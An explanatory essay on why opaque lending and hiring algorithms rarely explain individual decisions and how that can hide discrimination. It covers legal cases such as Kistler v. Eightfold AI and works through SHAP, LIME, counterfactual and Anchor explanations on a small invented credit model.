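# Why Opaque Algorithms Rarely Explain Individual Decisions, and How That Hides Discrimination

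## What does it mean to explain one decision made by an algorithm?

Algorithmic decision-making is the use of computer programs to decide, or help decide, how an institution treats a person. Banks use these programs to choose borrowers, employers to choose whom to interview, public agencies to award benefits, and parole boards to estimate who will reoffend. Most of the programs sort people by a prediction about them, and those people seldom learn the reasons for it. An algorithm is opaque when its output reaches people without a usable account of how it followed from the inputs, either because the owner keeps the workings secret or because they are too complicated to follow.

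When a bank refuses someone a loan without giving a reason, that person cannot tell whether the refusal was sound, based on a mistake in the file, or discriminatory. But "explanation" means several things in this field, and an explanation that serves one purpose can be useless for another.

### How a lender sorts applicants

Classification means assigning a case to a category, such as "approve" or "refuse". Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in the textbook chapter *Classification*, describe it as guessing an unknown outcome from things one can observe. A lender can't observe on the day of the application whether an applicant will repay, so it works from features, which are recorded facts about the person such as income or years in a job. A model turns the features into a score, often an estimate of the probability that the applicant will default. The lender then refuses everyone whose score falls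 on the wrong side of a threshold.

The best threshold depends on how much each kind of mistake costs the lender. If refusing a good borrower costs as much as accepting a bad one, the threshold should be a risk of 0.50. If a default loses 1.5 times what a repaid loan earns, the threshold should be 0.40. At that risk, the expected loss (0.40 × 1.5 = 0.60) equals the expected gain (0.60 × 1 = 0.60), and above it, lending loses money on average.

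In a machine-learning system, an algorithm produces the scoring rule from past data. The lender supplies past loans, each with the borrower's features and the outcome, and the algorithm searches for a rule whose scores fit those outcomes. With three yes-or-no features, there are only eight possible kinds of applicant, so a clerk could count the defaults among past borrowers of each kind instead. With thirty such features, there are more than a billion kinds, and nearly all of them have no past borrowers, so any score for a new applicant has to be based on people who share only some of that applicant's features.

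An invented lender, small enough to check by hand, uses three features, each equal to 0 or 1. L is low savings, S is short job tenure and P is living in district D. Its model is

Risk = 0.10 + 0.15L + 0.10S + 0.25(S × P)

and the lender refuses at a risk of 0.40 or more. Every applicant starts at 0.10. Low savings add 0.15 and short tenure adds 0.10. The last term adds 0.25 only for someone who has a short tenure and also lives in D, since the product S × P is otherwise zero. An applicant called Ana has L = S = P = 1, so her risk is 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.25 = 0.60, and the lender refuses her.

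Real models use far more features, and many have no formula that anyone could read like this. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, describes modern neural networks as large stacks of layers that each transform the inputs nonlinearly, so a person cannot easily trace how a given input affected the result. Górski adds that many banks prefer simpler models that their own staff can follow. Those models have a formula, but a customer would need some training to understand it.

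Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish two kinds of misclassification, or wrong decision. The first is a decision that doesn't match the truth about the person, such as refusing someone who would have repaid, even if all the evidence suggested they wouldn't. The second is a decision that the person's correct data don't warrant, such as refusing an applicant because the lender recorded the wrong income, even if the applicant would later have lost a job and defaulted. A lender that sets a threshold for its predictions accepts that it will sometimes refuse people who would have repaid, but it doesn't thereby accept refusing people because of false data.

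### One decision and the whole model

An individual explanation is an account of why one person received one output. Researchers call this a local explanation, while a global explanation describes how the model behaves in general. The two can differ. In Górski's example, a model gives income half the weight across all applicants, but credit history may have decided one applicant's case. A customer who learns only that income counts for half knows something true about the model but may still misunderstand why they were refused, because that figure summarises many people who may not be much like them.

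### Causes and justifications

Even an account of the particular decision in question may give only the cause of the output. Explaining a decision, in the narrow sense, means describing how it came about, while justifying it means giving reasons that make it acceptable. *Record Sufficiency* (2026), a paper on what institutions should record about their decisions, takes this distinction from Henin and Le Métayer and from Tajouri and colleagues.

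In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) imagine Aisha, a first-time buyer whom a bank refuses a mortgage because her debt-to-income ratio is too high. If the ratio on file is a clerical error, it fully explains the refusal but does not justify it.

Górski argues that consumers need the justification, and compares the bank with a court. The parties to a case expect a judge to give the facts, the relevant law and an argument that connects them, not a report of which neurons fired while the judge was thinking. A judge who has heard an expert witness also cannot just answer that the expert decided, and Górski would hold a bank to the same standard when it relies on a score from an outside agency.

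The comparison is a good one, but it also shows that a justification can hide the cause of a decision. Górski borrows it from legal realism, which separates what moves a judge, which may include bias or intuition, from the reasons the judge later writes down. Bank staff could likewise write a respectable justification for a refusal that was actually based on the applicant's race. Detecting this requires knowing the cause of the refusal as well as the justification.

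### What people use explanations for

Huang and Grote distinguish three purposes of explanation: to justify using a model at all, to guide recourse, and to support contestation. They do not claim the list is complete.

Their "justification" is broader than Górski's. It concerns an institution's choice to use the model on a whole population, and much of the evidence for it is statistical. Developers run the model on cases whose outcomes they already know and count the errors. If they test enough cases, and those cases resemble the people the institution will later assess, the error rate is a fair guide to future performance. This test works just as well for a model that nobody can interpret.

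Reliability alone is not enough, since the public may also want to know that the model performs similarly for different groups, or that it predicts the outcome that matters. Huang and Grote argue that developers and institutions should have to show all this, because ordinary people lack the expertise to check it. They note that Dishaw disagrees, holding that justifying an algorithmic decision must include the reasons for that particular decision. Dishaw has a point, at least from the applicant's perspective. If a model is right 95 times in 100, an unsuccessful applicant cannot tell from its record whether she is one of the five it got wrong.

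Recourse is what a person can change to get a different decision in future. Huang and Grote give the example of a job applicant who learns that one more internship would have led to an interview. This is a counterfactual explanation, because it identifies a change in the inputs that would have changed the output. Such an explanation helps only if the person can act on it. An applicant who learns that being three years younger would have led to an interview can't use that information. Even when the change looks feasible, the explanation may leave out how to make it. Karimi and colleagues, whose work Huang and Grote discuss, point out that features affect one another, as income affects savings, so advice that treats each feature separately can be unrealistic.

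Recourse also assumes that the original decision was correct. According to Freiesleben and colleagues, the applicant accepts that they would have defaulted on the loan and looks for a way to change both that fact and the decision, perhaps by paying off other debts.

Contestability is a person's ability to obtain grounds for having a past decision reviewed or reversed, because it may have been wrong. Aisha's ratio was fine all along, so advice to pay down her debts would be worse than useless. She needs to see the figure in the bank's file. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence that is enough to trigger a review from evidence that is enough to overturn the decision, and they require only the first, a serious possibility of error. The applicant has to find the error, and the institution may prefer that she doesn't, since it could lose trust or face a claim for damages. She also depends on the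 institution's records because, as *Record Sufficiency* points out, nobody can contest a rule or an input that was never recorded.

Alfrink and colleagues define contestability more broadly, to include protection against illegitimate and unaccountable systems. Their definition covers much of what Huang and Grote call justification. The narrower definition is more useful for judging explanations, because it requires asking what a particular person could do with a particular piece of information. For example, the remark about being three years younger is useless as recourse, but it could be the best evidence available to an applicant who suspects age discrimination. Huang and Grote expect such cases to be common, because the features that a decision-maker should not use tend to be ones that people cannot easily change.

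### Direct and indirect discrimination

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or sex, that the law bars decision-makers from acting on in certain decisions. For US lenders, the main statute is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974. *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), lists the attributes the Act covers: race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status and age, along with income from public assistance and the good-faith use of consumer-credit rights. A bank may not, for instance, deny someone a loan for being divorced.

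A proxy is a permitted feature that carries information about a protected attribute. A common example is the ZIP code, which reveals a lot about race in a highly segregated area. Proxies can also be much weaker. According to *Classification*, visits to Pinterest had a small correlation with being female in the United States, far too small to identify anyone's sex. But a browsing history contains many such weak proxies, and together they can predict sex quite accurately. Deleting a protected attribute from the data therefore leaves information about it in the other features.

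Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute, such as when an employer rejects a Black applicant it would have interviewed if he had been white. US lawyers call this disparate treatment. Indirect discrimination, which they call disparate impact, occurs when a neutral rule burdens one group more than others without adequate justification, even if nobody intended it to.

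For example, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025) that a model used by the student lender Earnest Operations factored in the average default rate at an applicant's college or university. This feature doesn't include race, but it allegedly penalized Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white applicants, in both approvals and loan terms. Earnest agreed to stop using it as part of the settlement.

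The US Supreme Court recognizes claims of indirect discrimination in employment and housing, but it has never ruled on whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act allows them. From 1977, federal regulators interpreted the Act as allowing them, based on congressional committee reports. The CFPB reversed that position in April 2026, arguing that the Act's text contains no language about effects. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations sued on October 29, 2026 to challenge the new rule. Rouzer wrote the report for the National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs together with the Legal Defense Fund.

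## Why are people so rarely told the reason?

Ana might get no reason for the invented lender's refusal because the lender won't give one, because she couldn't follow it, or because nobody at the bank could work it out. In *How the machine thinks*, Burrell (2016) distinguishes three forms of opacity in systems that classify and rank, such as spam filters, fraud detection and credit scoring: deliberate secrecy by a company or state, technical illiteracy, and the difficulty that comes from how machine learning works and the scale at which it operates.

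### Why one cure is not enough

One of Burrell's examples is a small neural network that recognizes handwritten digits. Students write programs like it for courses, so nothing about it is secret, and a trained reader can inspect every number inside. A person explaining how to recognize an 8 might mention two closed loops, one above the other. The network doesn't divide the task that way. Burrell looked at what its middle layer had learned and found nothing that corresponded to loops, bars or diagonal strokes.

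Her other main example is a spam filter that gives each word a weight and adds up the weights. She considers the familiar scam in which a stranger offers a share of a fortune. A human reader recognizes the story, but the filter ignores word order and uses only which words appear, many of them ordinary. If the filter's owner published the code, most people couldn't read it. Those who could would find a long list of weights that fully describes the calculation but isn't much like a reason.

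Even a simple model can be kept secret. The invented lender's whole model fits on one line, and Ana could check with a pencil that it gives her a risk of 0.60, but only if the lender shows her the line and she knows what S × P means.

### Deep opacity

Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, distinguishes three kinds of opacity by who lacks the reasons for a decision. He builds on the philosopher Paul Humphreys's idea that a process is opaque to a particular person at a particular time. In "shallow" opacity, the person affected doesn't know the reasons, but the institution does or could find out. A bank that tells a customer "the system has decided" may be able to say more. In "standard" or black-box opacity, the experts can't explain the output either. In "deep" opacity, nobody could ever remove the obscurity, however carefully the system was built.

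Burrell's opening description of opacity is that people who receive a decision rarely have any concrete sense of how or why it came about. Müller quotes this and classifies it as shallow opacity, which is a little unfair to her, since her account of machine learning covers the experts too. But his scheme is useful for deciding whom to blame, because if the opacity is shallow, someone is choosing to maintain it.

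Müller approaches deep opacity from data protection, where people want to know what an organization's data could reveal about them, rather than why they were refused a loan. Analysts often can't tell them, because the data may contain patterns that nobody has looked for yet. He describes how hospitals used to discard almost all the monitoring data from premature babies, until researchers found that it showed signs of dangerous conditions before any symptoms appeared. No doctor could have told the parents beforehand that the data contained these signs. Müller concludes that people often can't give informed consent to the use of their data, and that analysts can't guarantee anonymity.

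Deep opacity matters less for a decision that a bank made last week, because the inputs and the model are stored and an engineer with access can rerun the calculation, changing one input at a time. It matters more when an applicant first agrees to hand over data without knowing what a later model will infer from it.

### Who has the reason, and who pays for giving it

Employers and landlords often buy scores for applicants from another company. The vendor chose the training data and built the model, while the buyer sees only a number and perhaps a ranking. When a rejected applicant asks why, the employer or landlord may not know. The vendor might know, but it has no relationship with the applicant, who may never have heard of it.

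Contracts can make this worse. National Law Review describes a "liability squeeze" in hiring software, in which courts are holding vendors responsible more often while the vendors' contracts shift the risk to their customers. The employer then pays when the vendor's algorithm fails. This gives the employer a good reason to demand explanations before buying, but also a reason not to pass them on, since a rejected applicant could use them in court.

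The lawsuit *Mobley v. Workday* illustrates how fear of liability works in practice. The plaintiffs allege that the hiring-software company's screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability, and they sought its bias-testing data. Epstein Becker Green (2026), a law firm that advises employers, reports that a magistrate judge ruled in May 2026 that attorney-client privilege may protect some of the testing data that Workday prepared at its lawyers' direction. The plaintiffs can still seek the underlying facts about how the tools perform. A company that worries about what a test might find therefore has an incentive to run it through its lawyers, and applicants are unlikely to hear about the result unless they sue.

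Explanations also cost money. A firm that screens millions of candidates would have to produce millions of explanations, then employ people to answer the replies. An honest explanation may also reveal other people's data. If a model ranks an applicant low because she doesn't resemble the firm's best current employees, a full account of her score would include facts about those employees. A company can usually avoid this by describing the comparison in general terms, but that makes the explanation less useful for finding a mistake.

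### The case for secrecy

The best argument for keeping a scoring rule secret is that publishing it would hurt honest applicants. Suppose the invented lender publishes its formula on its website. Ana reads it and gives her cousin's address, which is outside district D. Her recorded risk falls from 0.60 to 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.35, and the lender approves her. If the original estimate was right, her real risk is still 0.60. If the lender gains 1 on a repaid loan and loses 1.5 on a default, it loses an average of 0.60 × 1.5 − 0.40 × 1 = 0.50 on each such loan.

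Lies like Ana's also hurt honest applicants. Suppose that a share x of the applicants whose files show a risk of 0.35 have lied about their address, as Ana did, and really have a risk of 0.60. The average risk in the group is then 0.35 + 0.25x, which reaches the lender's threshold of 0.40 when x = 0.20. So once one in five is lying, the lender does best to refuse the whole group, including the four in five who told the truth.

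The case for secrecy is even stronger for spam filters. A spammer can send a million messages, see which ones get through and reword the rest at almost no cost, so a filter's word weights would soon be useless if they were published. Burrell accepts that some secrecy is meant to prevent this kind of evasion, but she also takes seriously the suspicion that companies use secrecy to avoid regulation.

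Explaining individual decisions can also reveal a model that its owner wants to keep as a trade secret. Suppose the lender told each applicant their exact score, and a rival submitted applications for four invented people. The one with L = S = P = 0 gets 0.10, the one with only low savings gets 0.25, the one with only a short tenure gets 0.20, and the one with a short tenure and an address in D gets 0.45. If the rival knows the general form of the formula, it can work out all the weights (0.15, 0.10 and 0.25) by subtraction. The lender may have needed years and many bad loans to collect the data behind those numbers. The maker of COMPAS, a reoffending score that some US courts consult, has also relied on trade secrecy.

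People often make decisions without explaining them. Employers rejected applicants without giving reasons long before they had hiring software. Müller cites Zerilli and colleagues, who argue that critics apply a double standard when they demand more of algorithms than of humans.

These arguments justify less secrecy than institutions practice. The gaming argument is for hiding the rule, but Ana doesn't need the rule to find out whether her file is wrong. The lender could tell her that it has recorded low savings, a short time in her job and an address in D. If she has been in her job for six years, she will spot the mistake without learning any of the weights. The rival with four invented applicants would likewise get back only the facts it had made up.

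Gaming also depends on what people can fake, and a lender can check some facts by asking for proof of address or calling an employer to confirm a start date. Not every change of behavior is cheating. If someone reads that low savings count against her and saves more, and the savings make default less likely, the lender benefits too. The difficult cases are features that predict well only while nobody knows about them, such as the words in a spam message. A lender that used features like those to refuse people would have a real reason to hide them, but many applicants would want to know about them.

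Müller replies to the double-standard objection that nobody is asking for full transparency, only for some justification, and that people expect more justification when the stakes are high. The scale also differs, because a recruiter with a strange prejudice can turn people away from one firm, while a mistake in a score that a hundred firms buy can hurt an applicant's chances at all of them.

### *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*

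Eightfold AI is a California company whose software scores job applicants for large employers. Two applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued it on January 20, 2026. They object that they never got to see their scores, so under their theory they don't have to prove discrimination, or even that the scores were wrong.

According to Kistler and Bhaumik in *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act*, Eightfold gives each applicant a "Match Score" from 0 to 5, in half-point steps, and ranks the applicants for each job. They allege that employers typically review only the highly ranked candidates and often discard the others before anyone reads their applications. They say Eightfold has more than 100 customers, including Microsoft, PayPal and Morgan Stanley.

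Kistler has a computer science degree and about 19 years' experience in product and project management. On December 17, 2025, she applied for two senior product manager jobs at PayPal, through links that included "eightfold.ai/careers", and got no interview. She told The New York Times that "they're not giving me any feedback, so I can't address the issue," as quoted in LegalReader's *Job-Seekers Sue Eightfold AI for "Gatekeeping" Resumes* (2026). Bhaumik, who has more than ten years' experience in project management, applied to Microsoft for a job in "Responsible AI" and received an automated rejection two days later.

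The plaintiffs' lawyers could describe the scoring method in some detail because an Eightfold engineer had explained it on the company's website. The software first uses a language model to compare the applicant's résumé with the job description. It then calculates features such as the overlap in skills, the fit between past and future job titles, and the similarity to people who have done the job well. It also estimates how likely the applicant is to join a company like the one hiring. Finally, it combines the features into a score, using tens of millions of past pairs of candidates and jobs with known outcomes.

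The engineer calls the features "interpretable" and the last step "explainable". If that is right, much of the opacity here is what Müller calls shallow. Eightfold could presumably tell Kistler, for example, that it had judged her skills a good match but thought her unlikely to take the job. The comparison of texts in the first step is harder to explain, and Burrell's point about machine learning applies to it. But nobody had offered Kistler even the easier explanation, and she still doesn't know her own score, although anyone can read how the system treats applicants in general.

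This also weakens the lawsuit's factual claims. Kistler and Bhaumik allege that Eightfold gathered their social media profiles, location data and internet activity, but only "upon information and belief", which is how lawyers mark a claim their client believes but can't yet show. They cite Eightfold's privacy policy, which they say mentions data from LinkedIn, GitHub and Stack Overflow and inferences about an applicant's attitudes and intelligence. The policy supports the claim that Eightfold collects outside data on some applicants, but it doesn't establish what went into the two women's scores or that low scores were why they got no interviews.

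The legal theory comes from the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970, a federal law on companies that compile reports about people. Kistler and Bhaumik recall that its Senate sponsor, William Proxmire, described a firm with files on 45 million people. The files, he said, covered their drinking, marital quarrels and adultery, and drew largely on conversations with neighbors. The Act defines a consumer reporting agency as anyone who, for a fee, regularly engages in "assembling or evaluating" information on consumers to provide reports to third parties. These reports can concern a person's character or personal characteristics as well as their debts, and the Act covers their use in employment.

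If Eightfold is such an agency, employers have to tell applicants about the report, get their permission, and give them a copy before rejecting them because of it. Applicants can also dispute what is in it. The plaintiffs say none of this happened. They want to represent everyone in the United States whom Eightfold's tools evaluated within the time limit for suing. Willful violations of the Act can cost $100 to $1,000 each, and the similar California law the plaintiffs invoke sets a minimum of $10,000, so the total could be very large.

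Eightfold disputes the claims. It moved the case from state court to the federal court in San Francisco, where it called the complaint "a distorted account" of its platform and the law in its filing, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI removes privacy case to federal court* (2026). In April it asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the FCRA doesn't apply to software that analyzes information from applicants for an employer's internal use, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026).

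Polenberg (2026), a trial lawyer who represents businesses, defends a similar view in *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit*. He compares Eightfold to a company that sells database software, which doesn't become a reporting agency just because its customers store personal data in it. He wants the court to ask who gathered the information, who delivered a report to someone else, and who controlled the system. He also argues that the vendor never decides to assess anybody, because an AI model only produces an output when someone activates it.

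The point about activation is weak, since a credit bureau also sends a report when a lender asks. His question about who gathered the information is much better. If Eightfold only processed what Kistler typed into PayPal's form and PayPal's own records, it looks a lot like a software supplier. If it added facts about her from elsewhere, it looks more like the firms Congress had in mind in 1970. Eightfold's description of the score as a match with the employer's requirements helps its side of the argument, while the word "evaluating" in the statute helps the plaintiffs.

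The plaintiffs also cite a 2024 CFPB circular, in which the agency said that a company could fall under the Act by collecting data to train an algorithm that scores workers. The CFPB withdrew the circular in May 2025, so it now carries little weight. On October 1, 2026, Mills (2026) still wrote in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* that the court might or might not accept the consumer-reporting theory.

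A win would give applicants their files and a chance to correct them. That would help someone whose file contains another person's employment history a lot, but someone with an accurate file and a low score still wouldn't learn much about the reason for the score.

### What happens when people ask

Kistler couldn't have asked Eightfold for an explanation unless she had noticed its name in a web address. European researchers have studied an easier case, where customers know which company to ask and have a legal right to some information about automated decisions.

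In *An Empirical Investigation of the Right to Explanation Under GDPR in Insurance*, Dexe, Ledendal and Franke (2020) had customers ask seven insurers, covering 90 to 95 percent of the Swedish market, how they set home insurance prices. The answers varied a good deal. Some insurers gave examples or lists of factors, and some described the logic of the pricing. At least three responses probably came too late to comply with the law. In *Explaining Automated Decision-Making*, Dexe and colleagues (2022) repeated the exercise with 26 insurers in Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden, and again found gaps in what the companies disclosed.

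Mahieu, Asghari and van Eeten (2018), in *Collectively Exercising the Right of Access*, looked at requests for personal data more generally. Their participants sent over a hundred requests to organizations and shared the replies. The researchers found that many organizations didn't comply with the law. The quality of the answers varied widely, and the participants didn't think they had learned much about what the organizations did with their data.

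These are small studies with volunteers, and the insurance customers asked about a price rather than a rejection. An insurer also has less to fear from a curious customer than an employer has from a rejected applicant who may sue. Kistler would therefore probably get a worse answer than the insurance customers did.

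## Can the reason be worked out from the model?

Suppose the invented lender gives Ana its formula, its threshold and her whole file. She can see exactly how the lender calculated her risk of 0.60, and that it is above the threshold of 0.40. But she still can't tell how much her savings, her job tenure and her address each contributed to the refusal.

Researchers have developed dozens of methods for answering questions like this about models too big to read. Four of the best known are SHAP, LIME, counterfactual explanations and Anchors. They give different answers about Ana, even though her model is tiny and all the calculations are correct.

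### Why reading the model isn't enough

An obvious way to measure a feature's contribution is to remove it and see how far the risk falls. If Ana had good savings, her risk would fall by 0.15 to 0.45. If she lived outside D, it would fall by 0.25 to 0.35. If she had a long tenure, it would fall by 0.35 to 0.25, because both the tenure term and the joint term S × P would be removed.

These falls add up to 0.75, but there is only 0.50 to explain, because an applicant with none of the three features already has a risk of 0.10. Removing features one at a time counts the 0.25 from the joint term twice, once for tenure and once for the address. Adding each feature alone to an applicant who has none gives 0.15 for savings, 0.10 for tenure and nothing for the address, which leaves out the joint term. The formula doesn't determine how to divide the 0.25 between tenure and the address, because it takes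 both features to produce any of it.

Correlated features cause a different problem, because a model can use one in place of another. Suppose every past borrower in D had a short tenure and every borrower elsewhere had a long one. S, P and S × P would then be the same column of numbers in the lender's data. The lender could replace 0.10S + 0.25(S × P) with 0.35S or 0.35P without changing any past borrower's score. If the training algorithm happened to produce 0.35S, Ana could see from the formula that her tenure raised her risk by 0.35. That would be true of the formula, but it wouldn't show that tenure has more to do with default than living in D.

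In larger models, the internal quantities may not match any human concept, as with the middle layer of Burrell's digit network. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) points out that a text classifier may use word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers that mean nothing to a reader.

Large language models are even harder to explain. Some researchers try to trace "circuits" inside them or intervene directly on their internal representations. Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026) write in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* that this work takes deep technical expertise and may not produce an explanation that the people concerned can interpret. A language model will also state a reason when asked, but that reason is just more output.

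SHAP, LIME, counterfactuals and Anchors get around this without looking inside the model. Each method changes the inputs and records how the output changes, so it works on any model that someone can run.

### Shapley values

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, short for "Shapley additive explanations". SHAP is a form of feature attribution, which means it gives each feature a number for its share in one output. These numbers are Shapley values, which come from a 1953 game theory paper on how to divide what a group of players earns together.

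It's easy to work out Ana's by hand. We start with an applicant who has none of the three features and a risk of 0.10, then add Ana's features one at a time and note how much each one raises the risk. We repeat this for every possible order and average the increases for each feature.

Three features can be arranged in six orders, and low savings adds 0.15 in all of them. In the three orders where tenure comes before the address, tenure adds 0.10 and the address adds 0.25. In the three where the address comes before tenure, the address adds nothing and tenure adds 0.35. The averages are 0.225 for tenure, 0.15 for savings and 0.125 for the address, which add up to 0.50.

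For a model with M features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |T|! (M − |T| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T) ]

The sum runs over every set T of the other features, and |T| is the number of features in T. The term v(T) is the score when only the features in T are present, so v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T) is what feature i adds to that set. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in T come before i. With thirty features, there are more than half a billion sets T for each feature, so software usually estimates the values from a sample.

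Lundberg and Lee argue for Shapley values by proving that no other additive attribution has three properties they want:

- **Local accuracy:** the attributions add up to the score minus the baseline.
- **Missingness:** an absent feature gets zero.
- **Consistency:** if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, its attribution doesn't fall.

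Removing one feature at a time fails local accuracy, as Ana's 0.75 shows.

The proof gives a unique answer only after someone has decided how to represent an absent feature. Lundberg and Lee start from the average prediction, not from an applicant with none of these features. If half of all applicants have each feature, independently of the others, the average risk is 0.2875, and Ana's values become 0.144 for tenure, 0.094 for the address and 0.075 for savings. The address now counts for more than savings, whereas it counted for less against the all-zero baseline. If Ana is compared with a neighbor in D who has good savings and a long tenure, the address gets zero because both live there, while tenure gets 0.35 and savings 0.15.

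Correlation makes the choice harder. Suppose again that everyone in D has a short tenure and nobody else does, and that the lender's formula is 0.10 + 0.15L + 0.35S. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values using the expected score given the features already known. Since the address reveals the tenure, address and tenure split the credit equally, even though the formula never uses the address.

Software often fills in the missing features from other applicants at random, ignoring the correlation. The address then gets zero, which seems right, but the calculation now includes people in D with a long tenure, who don't exist. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) cites Chen and colleagues, who describe this as a choice between being "true to the model" and "true to the data". They don't think either is always right.

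### LIME

LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, stands for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". The idea is that even a very complicated model may look simple close to one person. The procedure has four steps:

1. Make up many variants of the person by changing some of the features at random.
2. Run the model on each variant and record its score.
3. Give each variant a weight that shrinks with its distance from the real person. Ribeiro and colleagues use exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance and σ controls how quickly the weight falls.
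4. Fit a short linear formula to the weighted scores, with a limit on how many features it can use. Its coefficients are the explanation.

Ana has only eight possible variants, counting herself, so the fit can use all of them without sampling. With equal weights, the best linear fit gives 0.225 for tenure, 0.15 for savings and 0.125 for the address. These match the Shapley values against the all-zero baseline, but only because the lender's formula never multiplies more than two features together. If the joint term were L × S × P, each feature's Shapley value for that term would be a third of the 0.25, while the equally weighted fit would give each feature a quarter of it.

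LIME normally gives more weight to variants that resemble the person. Suppose each feature keeps Ana's value with probability 0.9. Ana's own file then has a weight of 0.729, and the applicant with none of her features has 0.001. The fit now gives 0.325 for tenure, 0.225 for the address and 0.15 for savings.

The number for tenure rises because a short tenure adds 0.35 to the risk of someone in D but only 0.10 for someone elsewhere. With equal weights, half the variants are in D, so the average effect is 0.225. When variants close to Ana get more weight, those in D carry nine-tenths of the total, and the average is 0.9 × 0.35 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.325. As the weighting narrows further, the numbers approach the 0.35, 0.25 and 0.15 that come from removing one feature at a time.

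The narrower fit is more accurate for Ana, giving her a risk of 0.5975 where the equally weighted one gives 0.5375. But it is very inaccurate for people unlike her, and gives the applicant with none of her features an impossible probability of −0.1025. Ribeiro and colleagues only require the formula to be accurate near the person being explained, so this isn't a flaw by LIME's standards. They warn that if a model is highly nonlinear even close to that person, there may be no accurate linear explanation.

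Lundberg and Lee object that LIME's weights are guesswork. They worked out the weights that make the same kind of fit produce Shapley values, and called the method Kernel SHAP. Its linear formula must match the model's output exactly for both the baseline and the person.

### Counterfactual explanations and Anchors

A counterfactual explanation, such as "you would have been approved for a smaller loan", describes a change that would have led to a different decision, without dividing up the score. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed giving people such explanations to help them understand decisions, contest them and get different ones in future. Goethals and colleagues trace the method back to a 2014 paper by Martens and Provost on classifying text.

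Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, give the standard definition. If h is the model's decision and x is the person's file, the task is to find the change δ that

minimizes cost(δ), subject to h(x with δ applied) = the desired decision.

The function cost(δ) can count the features changed or measure how much effort the change would take. Wachter and colleagues used a softer version, which minimizes a penalty for missing the desired output plus λ × cost(δ), where λ sets how much cost(δ) matters.

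Changing one feature at a time and comparing the resulting risk with 0.40 gives Ana's counterfactuals. A long tenure lowers her risk to 0.25 and an address outside D lowers it to 0.35, so the lender would approve her in either case. Ana therefore has two counterfactuals that each change a single feature. Good savings lower her risk only to 0.45, so she can also be told truthfully that even if her savings had been good, the lender would have refused her. Researchers call this a semifactual, or "even if", explanation. A strange counterfactual may make Ana suspect the model, but as Freiesleben and colleagues argue, its strangeness alone can't prove the decision about her was wrong.

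Anchors, a later method by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, produces a rule that is enough to fix the decision. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, define an anchor as a set of conditions A, all true of the person, such that

P( the output stays the same | A holds ) ≥ 1 − δ

where δ is now a small tolerance for exceptions. There's also a requirement on coverage, which is how many cases the rule applies to.

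The search can start with single conditions. If all eight kinds of applicant are equally common, the lender refuses half of those with a short tenure, half of those in D and a quarter of those with low savings, so none of these conditions is enough on its own. Two kinds of applicant have both a short tenure and an address in D. Their risks are 0.45 and 0.60, and the lender refuses both. Ana's anchor is therefore "short tenure and lives in D", which has no exceptions and covers two of the eight kinds.

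### Every answer about Ana

| Question about Ana | Savings | Tenure | Address |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far does the risk fall if this feature alone changes? | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| What is its Shapley value, starting from an applicant with none of the features? | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.125 |
| What is its average effect across all eight kinds of applicant? | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.125 |
| What is its average effect among applicants mostly like Ana? | 0.15 | 0.325 | 0.225 |
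| Would changing it alone reverse the refusal? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Is it part of the rule that guarantees refusal? | No | Yes | Yes |

Savings have a higher Shapley value than the address, even though a different address would have got Ana the loan and better savings wouldn't. Savings never change this lender's decisions, because only applicants with a short tenure and an address in D reach 0.40, and they reach it whatever their savings are.

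The Shapley values in the table are consistent with the counterfactual because they divide up the score, while the counterfactual concerns the decision. One can also calculate Shapley values for the decision, counting a refusal as 1 and an approval as 0. Tenure and the address then get 0.5 each, and savings get 0.

An analyst who wants to know why the lender expects to lose money on Ana should use the score, and the explanation should include her savings. But the same numbers could mislead Ana. If she heard that savings were the second biggest factor, she might borrow from her family to build them up, reapply next month and be refused again at 0.45.

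The other rows are also useful. The effect of changing one feature alone is the right number for predicting what a single correction to her file would do, but it can't be used to divide up the total, because these effects add up to more than the total. The average effect across all eight kinds of applicant gives some indication of how the lender treats people generally, but it doesn't describe any one applicant. The average tenure effect is 0.225, while the effect for each applicant is either 0.10 or 0.35.

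### Disagreement on real models

Nobody can check these methods' answers by hand when a model has hundreds of features, so it matters how often the methods conflict. Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks. Sarpong and Commey report that the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means two methods rank the features identically and 0 means their rankings are unrelated. According to Patel, the same study found that practitioners usually settle these conflicts with ad hoc rules of thumb.

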